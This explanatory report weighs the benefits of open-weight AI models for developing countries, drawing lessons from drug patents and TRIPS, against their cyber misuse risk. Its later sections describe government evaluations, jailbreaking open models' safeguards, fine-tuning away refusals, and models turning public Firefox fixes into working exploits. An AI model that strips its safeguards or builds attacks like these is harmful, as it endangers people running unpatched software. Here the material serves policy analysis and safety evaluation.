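# Open AI models for developing countries and the risk of proliferation: lessons from access to medicines

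## Background: model weights, drug patents and who goes without

Anyone may download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computers. A country with little money and no AI laboratory of its own can therefore use and adapt a capable model without asking a foreign company for permission. People who want to break into a hospital's computers can also use these models without permission. Governments and companies disagree about how far such models should spread, and medicines offer a precedent. In 1995 a trade agreement began to oblige most of the world to honour drug patents, most of them held by companies from rich countries. Governments, charities and drug makers have since tried various arrangements to get the drugs to people who could not afford them.

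### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. When training ends, nearly everything the model can do is stored in those weights. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, has 405 billion of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need in order to use a released model, reports that loading it takes between 405 and 810 gigabytes of memory, depending on how precisely the computer stores each number. A file of that size fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file and the necessary computers can run the model, and can also change it by training it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

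Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer can still keep the training data and code secret. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, therefore calls the popular phrase "open-source AI" imprecise in *AI openness*, a summary of a report for policymakers, and treats openness as a matter of degree.

Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means the model's weights stay on the provider's computers and the user reaches the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can therefore check who its customers are, monitor what they do and cut any of them off. It can also change the model without notice, and customers have to trust it with whatever they send. People who run the weights themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, don't depend on an outside service, and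 can use the model without anyone monitoring them.

Running a large open-weight model on one's own machines is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the processors for DeepSeek v3, one of the best open-weight models of early 2025, at about $256,000, not including servers, though smaller related models ran on a personal computer. Many users of open-weight models therefore pay a cloud company to run them. This is also hosted access, but a customer dropped by one host can switch to another or buy machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, so customers can use the model only where the developer allows.

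A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. It can delete the file from its own site, but other people's copies remain, as do any altered versions they have passed on. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A licence can forbid this, but the developer has to find the offender before it can enforce the licence. According to the OECD summary, after release "control over how the model is used is effectively lost".

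In December 2026 the strongest closed models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Chinese lead is fairly new. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote in February that the open models people argued about had all been Chinese for a year, where earlier they were almost always Meta's. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are among the Chinese suppliers; OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published weights. How far the open models trail depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on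 public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that the public tests flatter open models somewhat. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company announced in July, has 2.8 trillion weights and was then by far the largest open-weight model. On Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 12 of 35, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

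### Patents and the TRIPS agreement

When a government grants a patent, the inventor gains the right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention for a limited time. A patented drug still has to pass the regulator's tests before it can be sold, as the WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) explains. In exchange for the patent, the inventor must publish a description clear enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. Competitors can therefore read how to make a patented pill but are legally barred from making it, whereas the owner of a closed AI model relies mainly on keeping others from obtaining the model's weights. The usual argument for patents is that drugs can cost an enormous amount to develop, and a firm that expected rivals to copy its drug at once would have little reason to spend the money.

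Until the 1990s each country decided for itself whether to grant patents on medicines, and many chose not to. In the middle of the twentieth century half the members of the Paris Convention, the main international patent treaty, refused patents on medicines, agricultural technologies or both. Many of these countries were European, according to Baker's *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (2025). Such rules let India and Canada build industries that made generics, which are copies of a medicine made by a firm other than its originator. Eba Nguema (2026) notes in *Access to Medicines and Intellectual Property* that generics sometimes cost half as much as the original.

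The World Trade Organization (WTO) ended that freedom for most of its members. In 1995 the WTO's TRIPS agreement (short for Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights) took effect and set minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property. Members had to offer patents in every field of technology, including medicines, for at least 20 years from the date of application. No country could join the WTO without accepting TRIPS, because membership is a "package deal", according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade-related aspects of IP rights*. Poorer countries got more time to comply.

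| WTO members | Date by which they had to grant drug patents |
|---|---|
| Developed countries | 1 January 1996 |
| Developing countries | 1 January 2000 |
| Developing countries that had not patented medicines as products | 1 January 2005 |
| Least developed countries | At first 1 January 2006; now 1 January 2033 under an exemption for medicines, and 1 July 2034 under one for nearly all of TRIPS |

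The 2005 deadline mattered well beyond the countries it bound, because it applied to India, whose firms exported generic drugs. Thirteen members, including India and Brazil, notified the WTO of a "mailbox" for drug patents. Countries that did not yet grant such patents had to accept applications from 1995 onwards and store them, with their original filing dates, until the delay ran out. After that, Indian firms could no longer freely copy newly patented drugs, at home or for export. Eba Nguema writes that drug companies had not rushed to seek patents in Africa, but African countries lost out anyway because the firms that had sold them generics could no longer do so.

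WTO members have repeatedly postponed the deadline for the poorest countries to comply with TRIPS. In 2015 they renewed the exemption for medicines for 17 years. UNAIDS welcomed the decision in *Extended TRIPS transition period for pharmaceutical products* (2015) but regretted that it was not indefinite. In June 2021 WTO members extended the general exemption by 13 years (UN, 2021).

American and European patients had effective combinations of HIV drugs from 1996, but wide access in Africa came more than a decade later. Baker attributes the delay partly to patents. African countries also had too little money and too few health workers, so it is hard to separate the deaths caused by patents from those caused by these other problems.

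The options that TRIPS leaves to governments are called "TRIPS flexibilities", and they include the transition periods. Governments may also make limited exceptions to patent rights, for instance by letting a generic maker prepare its application for marketing approval before the patent expires. They may allow traders to import a drug that the patent owner has sold more cheaply abroad. Baker considers the compulsory licence the main flexibility. It is a government's permission to use a patent without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Article 31 of TRIPS allows such licences, and the WTO's Doha Declaration of 2001 reaffirmed the right to grant them.

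Countries can benefit from their legal rights only if officials know how to use them. Guinea, Mozambique and Zambia all went through the Article 31 procedure in 2004 and 2005 to obtain HIV drugs, although as least developed countries they could have relied on their exemption instead. Eba Nguema attributes such cases partly to national patent laws that governments had never brought into line with what TRIPS permits.

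### Which countries count as developing

Trade law does not define "developing country". WTO members declare themselves developed or developing, and other members can object when one of them claims the benefits. From here on, "developing country" means any economy below the World Bank's high-income group, which is a more workable definition. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that the Bank sorts economies each July into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high-income groups by national income per person. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list kept by an American accreditor of pharmacy schools, puts Brazil in the upper-middle group and India in the lower-middle one. China is also in the upper-middle group, so the main supplier of open weights is itself a developing country by this measure.

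The least developed countries are a much smaller group, and the United Nations decides which countries belong. Under the UN's published criteria, a country must have an average income below $1,088 a head to join (the figure from the 2024 review), along with poor results in health and education and an economy or environment that is unusually exposed to shocks. After Laos left on 24 November 2026, 43 countries remained, 13 of which were in the process of leaving (WTO, 2026). Countries that leave lose the TRIPS exemptions that come with the status. Bangladesh was due to leave on the same day as Laos but asked for more time. The General Assembly gave it until November 2029 and also granted Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026).

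Least developed countries and middle-income countries often want different things from the same rules. Malawi does not have to enforce drug patents until the 2030s, but its small, poor market gives manufacturers little reason to build a factory there. India and Brazil have far more buyers, but TRIPS has bound both since 2005 at the latest. Rich countries give up little by making exceptions for the poorest countries, which account for very little of world trade, so special treatment has increasingly been reserved for that group. The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* reports that 15% of the WTO's decisions and agreements on special treatment in its first decade were for least developed countries only, and that the share was more than 60% by the 2010s. Drug companies make a similar distinction when they license generic makers to supply poorer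 countries. Baker reports that they often leave out upper-middle-income countries, where they hope to charge more. A poor patient in Brazil can therefore have a worse chance of getting a cheap copy of a new drug than a poor patient in Malawi.

No treaty classifies countries this way for AI, but the same differences in wealth still matter. A Brazilian ministry could probably find $256,000 for processors, but that is a major expense for a government whose citizens each earn less than $1,100 a year.

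### The dispute over open weights

Drugs and AI models both cost a great deal to create and little to copy, although running a model takes expensive machines. A few firms in a few countries hold the best of them. Those firms set terms that suit their main markets, and people elsewhere go without something that would cost little more to supply. The dispute over medicines was largely about who would pay for research if everybody could copy the results. Copying model weights also raises a safety problem, because a copied model can be used to harm people other than its user, whereas a copied pill acts on the patient who takes it.

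Those who want capable weights to stay public worry about dependence on foreign providers. A company that hosts a model, or the government that regulates it, can cut off a customer or a whole country, and the company can also raise the price or retire the model. A health ministry that has built its patient records around the service would then have no good alternative. If the ministry holds the weights, it can keep the records in the country, adapt the model to languages that a foreign provider finds unprofitable, and keep using the model if relations with the provider or its government worsen. The OECD summary lists local adaptation and sovereignty among the main benefits of openness, and it mentions health care and national security as fields where data may be too sensitive to share.

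Those who want limits start from the same fact, that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. A provider can close the account of a customer it catches preparing an attack, but a developer that has published its weights will probably never learn of the attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet on users' machines, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Banks and clinics in poorer countries use the same browsers as everyone else, and many have fewer people to repair the damage, so a release meant to help those countries can also expose them to attack. The OECD summary lists automated cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent among the harms. It describes help with biological or chemical weapons as possible but uncertain, for lack of evidence.

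Both worries are reasonable, and much of the disagreement is about facts. One disputed question is the size of the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If Chinese companies keep publishing models a few months behind the best, an American company that withholds its weights may make little difference to attackers or health ministries. Another question is whether a provider could guarantee hosted access firmly enough that a country would be no worse off without the weights. A ministry that downloads a model can keep it, but still depends on the same foreign laboratory to publish the next version.

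## What downloadable weights give a developing country

Kenyan women can text questions about their pregnancies to PROMPTS, a service run by the Nairobi non-profit Jacaranda Health, and get answers in Swahili. It is one of the better-documented uses of an open-weight model in a poorer country. In 2019, once messages had passed 1,000 a day, Jacaranda added a simple AI program that sorted them by urgency and sent pre-written replies, according to IDRC, a Canadian agency that helped pay for the next version. That version, finished in 2024, is UlizaLlama, a language model Jacaranda made by training Meta's Llama on more Swahili and then on over a million health questions and answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a supplier to the project, reports that the model can answer 70% of incoming questions, which leaves staff free for the urgent ones.

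By February 2025 three million mothers had registered, and the service was receiving about 12,000 questions a day, according to IDRC. AI4D, a programme that funds AI work in developing countries, credits PROMPTS with raising prenatal check-ups by 20% and doubling the use of family planning after birth. Those results are for the whole service, including its routine health messages and human help desk, so it is hard to say what the language model added. The service costs about $2.50 per mother. Kenyan counties pay a tenth of that and donors pay the rest, according to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*.

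A hosted closed model might have done the same job. That possibility affects every benefit people claim for open weights, but it weakens some claims more than others.

### Cost

The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese open-weight model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he adapted the model with around a million legal files and spent about $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons told the agency that Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

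Xinhua is Chinese state media, and the estimate is Simons's own. It also looks high. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), according to 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. At that price, a million dollars buys 40 billion tokens, or about 30,000 words of output for each of his files. The estimate makes more sense if it includes years of customers' searches.

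Still, Chinese models are cheaper. The same summary gives a price of about $3.40 for Moonshot's Kimi. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses both Chinese and Western models. It told Xinhua that the Chinese ones gave comparable results for less money on high-volume work such as extracting data from documents.

Customers can get much of this saving without downloading the weights, because $3.40 is the price of using Kimi on someone else's computers. The weights affect that price indirectly, since any company with enough hardware can download them and offer the same model for less.

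### Local languages

AI companies tend to add languages in order of their number of speakers and potential revenue. Uganda has about 40 languages, most of them far down that list. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma et al., 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 to nearly all of them.

Much of the work was finding text. The team scanned out-of-print books and dictionaries, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk radio. They then trained Qwen to predict the next piece of text across about 750 million characters of this material. This stage took around eight hours on eight H200 processors for the larger of two models. Next, they trained it on examples of instructions with good responses, mostly translations. The result translated well but got stuck in loops and made things up when people chatted with it, so the team finally trained it on pairs of better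 and worse answers.

Professional translators translated 100 sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages to test the models. The translation score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short strings of letters a model's translation shares with a professional's. It is averaged over translation into and out of English. The knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili.

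| Model | Translation score | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.40 | 42% |
| Qwen 3 32B, before adaptation | 0.19 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.29 | 65% |

Adaptation doubled Qwen's translation score. In 24 of the 31 languages, the adapted model, Sunflower, translated better than the best closed models in the test, though it scored far below GPT-4o on general knowledge. Those closed models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have caught up. Akera and colleagues also don't report how many people use Sunflower, and their test scores don't show whether farmers benefit from it.

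Even so, this benefit would have been the hardest to get through hosted access. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the provider decides how much training to allow and keeps the altered copy. With downloadable weights, Sunbird could adapt Alibaba's model to Acholi without first convincing Alibaba that the language was worth supporting.

Adaptation can also make a model worse. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Odunsi, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two models that the Nigerian organisation HelpMum had made from it. The maternal health model, trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers, scored 4.9% higher overall than plain Llama. The vaccination model, trained on 9,000, scored 5.2% lower than plain Llama, with 400% more safety concerns. Odunsi attributes the difference to the quality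 of the training data.

### Data, connections and cut-offs

Jacaranda Health promotes UlizaLlama as a model that small teams can host themselves with "complete data privacy". For PROMPTS, however, Jacaranda made the usual choice and built its databases on Amazon's cloud. Vota (2026) points out in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* that most African data already sits on servers in Europe and North America, where foreign law applies to it. Downloadable weights make it possible to keep data at home, but this is not yet common practice.

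Being able to run a model locally matters more where the law requires it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A hospital in such a country may not be legally allowed to send patient records to a model hosted abroad. A company that doesn't release its model's weights could open a local data centre, but is unlikely to do so for a small, poor market.

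Small open models can also run without an internet connection. In September 2026, the cryptocurrency company Tether released translation models for 19 African languages that work offline on phones and laptops (Whitehead, *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*, 2026). *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a tablet. The assistant needs a device with six gigabytes of memory, or four for a smaller version.

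MAM-AI also shows how early most of this work is. Its developers have tested it only on benchmark questions, with other language models grading the answers. It works in English, in a place where nurses and patients speak Swahili. All the timings come from one expensive tablet. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of 232 papers on small language models for the global South, found that only 36 involved a real deployment.

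Many people who might benefit from offline models cannot run them. A Gates Foundation officer told 钱 (2026), in *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？*, that about 60% of the farming population in some places where the foundation works still use basic phones. PROMPTS avoids this problem by using text messages. The phone needs a signal but no data plan, and the model runs on a server, so it could just as easily be a closed model.

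A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model even if its developer cuts off access. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Vota cites this in arguing for small models that run on health workers' own phones, where no foreign official can disable them.

The supply of new versions is less secure. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Such restrictions would leave Sunbird with the version of Qwen it already has. That version might be good enough for translating Acholi for years, but an ageing model would lose its value much sooner in a task like defending a bank's network, where attackers keep getting better tools.

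### Skills and safety testing

It is plausible that open weights build local skills, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Sunbird is one of the better examples. Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that for newer work its developer switched from Qwen to Google's Gemma, which costs about the same to train, needs less computing power to run, fits on phones and handles speech as well as text. A team that has learned to adapt one model and collected its own data can use those skills and that data with another model. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, is probably right to warn in the university's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us* that openness builds local skills only in countries that also invest in education, research and infrastructure.

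Some local safety testing doesn't require downloadable weights, because anyone with an account can ask a model questions and grade the replies. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Kenya, where doctors rated answers to 507 cases without knowing who or what had written them. Both tests included closed models from OpenAI and Google.

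Researchers need the weights to repeat a test on the same version later, to examine how the model works inside, or to fix the problems they find. Sunbird invited the public to "break the system", and volunteers reported that its Sunflower model invented facts and sometimes replied in the wrong language. The team then wrote extra training examples to correct these problems, although some remained. With a closed model, the team could only have reported the problems to the company that owned it.

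*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in languages including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Such tests matter beyond the countries concerned, because most testing is in English and a model may give dangerous help in one language that it refuses in another. An essay on African safety research from Brookings, an American think tank, raises the same concern and quotes a researcher, Sienka Dounia, who met with scepticism when he asked developers for access to their models. Researchers do not need to ask for access when a model's weights are published.

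Anyone who can change a model to correct it can also bias it. When the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower why Ugandan members of parliament are paid so much, the model replied that they work hard and that the money attracts talent. One flattering answer is not evidence that anyone in Uganda arranged it, but the project fears that governments could use local models to control what people read in languages that big technology companies neglect.

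### How many people use open models

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

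Developers complained about deploying, scaling and maintaining open models and paying for the infrastructure, but rarely about the models' quality. Money alone doesn't seem to solve these problems, since the production rate for open models is only slightly higher at large enterprises (57%) than at small businesses (53%), while the rate for closed models rises from 54% to 73%. Outside help may do more. Business Standard (2026) reports from the same research that AI projects supported by an established vendor reach production 67% of the time.

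These are averages for developers everywhere who had already decided to use AI, so they probably understate the difficulty for a clinic in Malawi. Figures for poorer countries are less precise. Munga reports that developers have published more than 150,000 altered versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 83,000 for Google's models. These are counts of files, not users, and many of the files come from rich countries and from China.

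Microsoft's researchers found that DeepSeek had widened the use of AI across the developing world because it was free and open, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. But DeepSeek also runs a free chatbot, and most of its users have never downloaded any weights, so DeepSeek's popularity may have more to do with the free app than with the downloadable weights.

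### The shortage of computing power

Developers often store each weight, or parameter, in four bits (half a byte) to save space. At that size, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill about 1.4 terabytes. An H200, the processor that Sunbird used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 takes ten of them and leaves only about ten gigabytes free for everything else, including the text the model is working on. Servers usually come with eight of these processors, so a realistic minimum is two servers with sixteen processors in total.

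An 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, but it contains much less knowledge than a larger model. On the knowledge test that Akera and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32% across three African languages, where guessing would get about 25%. Newer small models are better, but the models a laptop can run are still far less capable than K3.

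Solaiman and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek v3's processors cost $256,000, which gives a rough idea of the price of the larger machine. DeepSeek v3's 671 billion weights, at eight bits each, take up about half as much memory as K3. Doubling the price gives just over half a million dollars for K3, before servers, cooling, electricity and staff.

Renting computing power avoids the initial cost of buying hardware, but few data scientists in a study cited by Brookings paid for it. The study covered users of Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions. Only 1% had graphics processors on their own premises, and 4% paid for cloud access. Most of those who paid could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an older Nvidia processor. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools.

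Renting one processor for two hours a day at $1,000 a month costs about $16 an hour. At that rate, ten processors running day and night would cost around $120,000 a month. A government renting in bulk should pay far less, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Sunflower's main training run took 64 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,000 at the same rate. A small team with a grant can therefore afford to adapt a medium-sized model, but running a giant one around the clock would be a serious expense even for a ministry.

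Vota gives a rough idea of how many countries have the machines. He writes that the United States and China operate more than 90% of the world's usable AI computing power, and that over 150 countries, including all of Africa, have almost none. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity. A country with almost no computing power might still have sixteen processors at a university, but those would run only one copy of K3, which can serve a limited number of people at once. A national health or school service would need many copies and steady power. Brookings reports that sub-Saharan countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year.

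### Open models on other people's servers

Most people in poorer countries will therefore reach the larger open models through a cloud company, as many customers already do. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, open models handle about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts. These customers have arguably just replaced one foreign supplier with another, because their data still leaves the country and the host can still close their account. Reda Sadki, who runs a foundation that trains health workers, describes the general problem in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026).

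"You can download a model," he writes. "You cannot download a data centre."

Downloadable weights let companies compete to host the same model. Only Anthropic and the cloud companies it authorises can sell access to Claude, whereas anyone with enough processors can offer Kimi or Qwen. Competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, which has been falling. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a six- to fifty-fold drop in three years, though better chips and more efficient models must account for much of it. If one host drops a customer, the customer can also take its prompts and any adapted weights to another.

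Being able to change hosts protects customers well if a company refuses to serve them, but less well if a government does, because all hosts need the same scarce processors and most of those are in two countries. An order from Washington could apply to many American hosts at once, and their customers would then need to find a host elsewhere with spare capacity. Changing hosts can also change how a model behaves. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports a 15-point difference in behaviour between two hosts serving identical GLM weights, because of the filters around the model. A clinic that changed hosts would therefore have to test its system again.

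Most advocates of "AI sovereignty" now accept that full independence is unachievable. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop in June 2026, suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what governments want, the ability to act on their own choices. It expects them to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. Sadki similarly defines sovereignty as being able to choose a system, leave it and judge whether it works. Vota would have African countries own the cheap parts, such as local data, testing and small models on phones, and give up on training frontier models, which he regards mostly as a way to sell Nvidia chips.

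On this view, a country doesn't need to run K3 for everyone. A modest machine and a few people who know how to use it would keep essential services going in an emergency and strengthen the government's position when it bargains with hosts. The value of this depends on what the country needs AI for. Models well behind the best can handle translation, legal searches and routine health questions. The Stanford memo notes that governments may still want frontier models for a few special purposes. One is probably finding security flaws in a national payment system before criminals do, since a model several months behind the attackers' may not be good enough for that.

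## What releasing weights adds to the risk, and how far filtering and delay reduce it

By 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had caught several groups of government-backed hackers using OpenAI's models and had disrupted their work. They could do this because the models ran on computers the companies controlled. OpenAI told the American government that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without ever contacting OpenAI. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), repeats this argument but adds that these hackers had used closed models, so others may do the same even when open ones are available.

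Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

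Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2's successor and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but their result fits CAISI's.

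A firm can't take back weights once it has published them, which is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. The firm can still publish them a year later, but in the meantime a group like Sunbird has to work with an older model.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release can be written as a difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = E(harm with release) − E(harm without release)

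The E stands for expected value, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose criminals with existing tools would do $100 million of damage to a country's banks in a year, and $108 million if a new model's weights were public. The marginal risk is $8 million. If the banks could also use the model to find and fix their own flaws, the damage might fall to $95 million, and the marginal risk would be minus $5 million.

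Most of the disagreement is about the second term. Without the release, an attacker might use an older open model, trick a closed one or hire a hacker. A rival might also publish an equally capable model five months later, so the release would add only five months of harm. People who expect rivals to catch up quickly therefore tend to think the marginal risk of any one release is small.

Developers may be right about the risk each release adds and still miss the total, because every published model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next developer compares its own. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 5%, no single increase is alarming, but together they raise it by 63%.

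When the NTIA considered marginal risk in 2024, it had little evidence. It called the extra risk that open models posed in military and intelligence research "unknown", and recommended that, for now, the government collect evidence and monitor the risks instead of restricting weights. In much of its reasoning, the NTIA assumed that American open models were ahead. It worried that China would build on them, and hoped that developing countries would adopt them rather than models from America's rivals.

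The best open models are now Chinese, and American companies build on them. Governments have begun to test open models for dangerous skills. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing were both considering limits on Chinese weights. But the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

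### How many months open models trail

To estimate the gap, evaluators find a closed model that scored about the same as an open model on a set of tests, then count the months between their releases. AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only a model nearly seven months older.

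Other evaluators get different answers. CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

| Evaluator and date | Open model | Skill tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best available | general | about 3 |
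| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best since January, on average | general | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and concluded that it was narrowing, but the newest estimate is back near the bottom of that range. Six months is a reasonable working figure for cyber skills.

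A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. A six-month lag matters more after such a jump than when progress is slow.

### Cyberattacks

AISI and CAISI both test models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI and AISI tested together in July, averaged step 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so six and seven times.

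The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. The test network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately left open. CAISI and AISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access and told it to.

Attacks also cost less with open models. AISI priced one long attempt on the network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

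Three weeks after the K3 results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, reports a score of 54% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, K3 scored 32% and Claude Fable 5 scored 78%. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models, but it was far ahead of anything an attacker could previously download.

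Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on real software in the Firefox experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox and the public changes made since. The model worked out which changes were security fixes and built an attack from them. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read any file on the computer (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

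*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news item about the experiment, adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours per release. In every case, it also found and used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 was spent on attempts, so the danger varies considerably between products.

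There is much less evidence from documented misuse than from tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents, software that lets a model carry out many steps on its own, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios doesn't say which model the agents used. The case shows that attackers use free tools, but it doesn't show that they needed open weights.

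A month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

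Black October is ambiguous evidence against him. People disclose flaws so that others can fix them, so a rush of disclosures partly reflects defenders at work. Lambert also points out that even with an exploit, someone attacking Firefox users still has to get them to visit the page. But someone who misuses a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and the victim may never find out which model was involved, so few cases might be known even if misuse were common.

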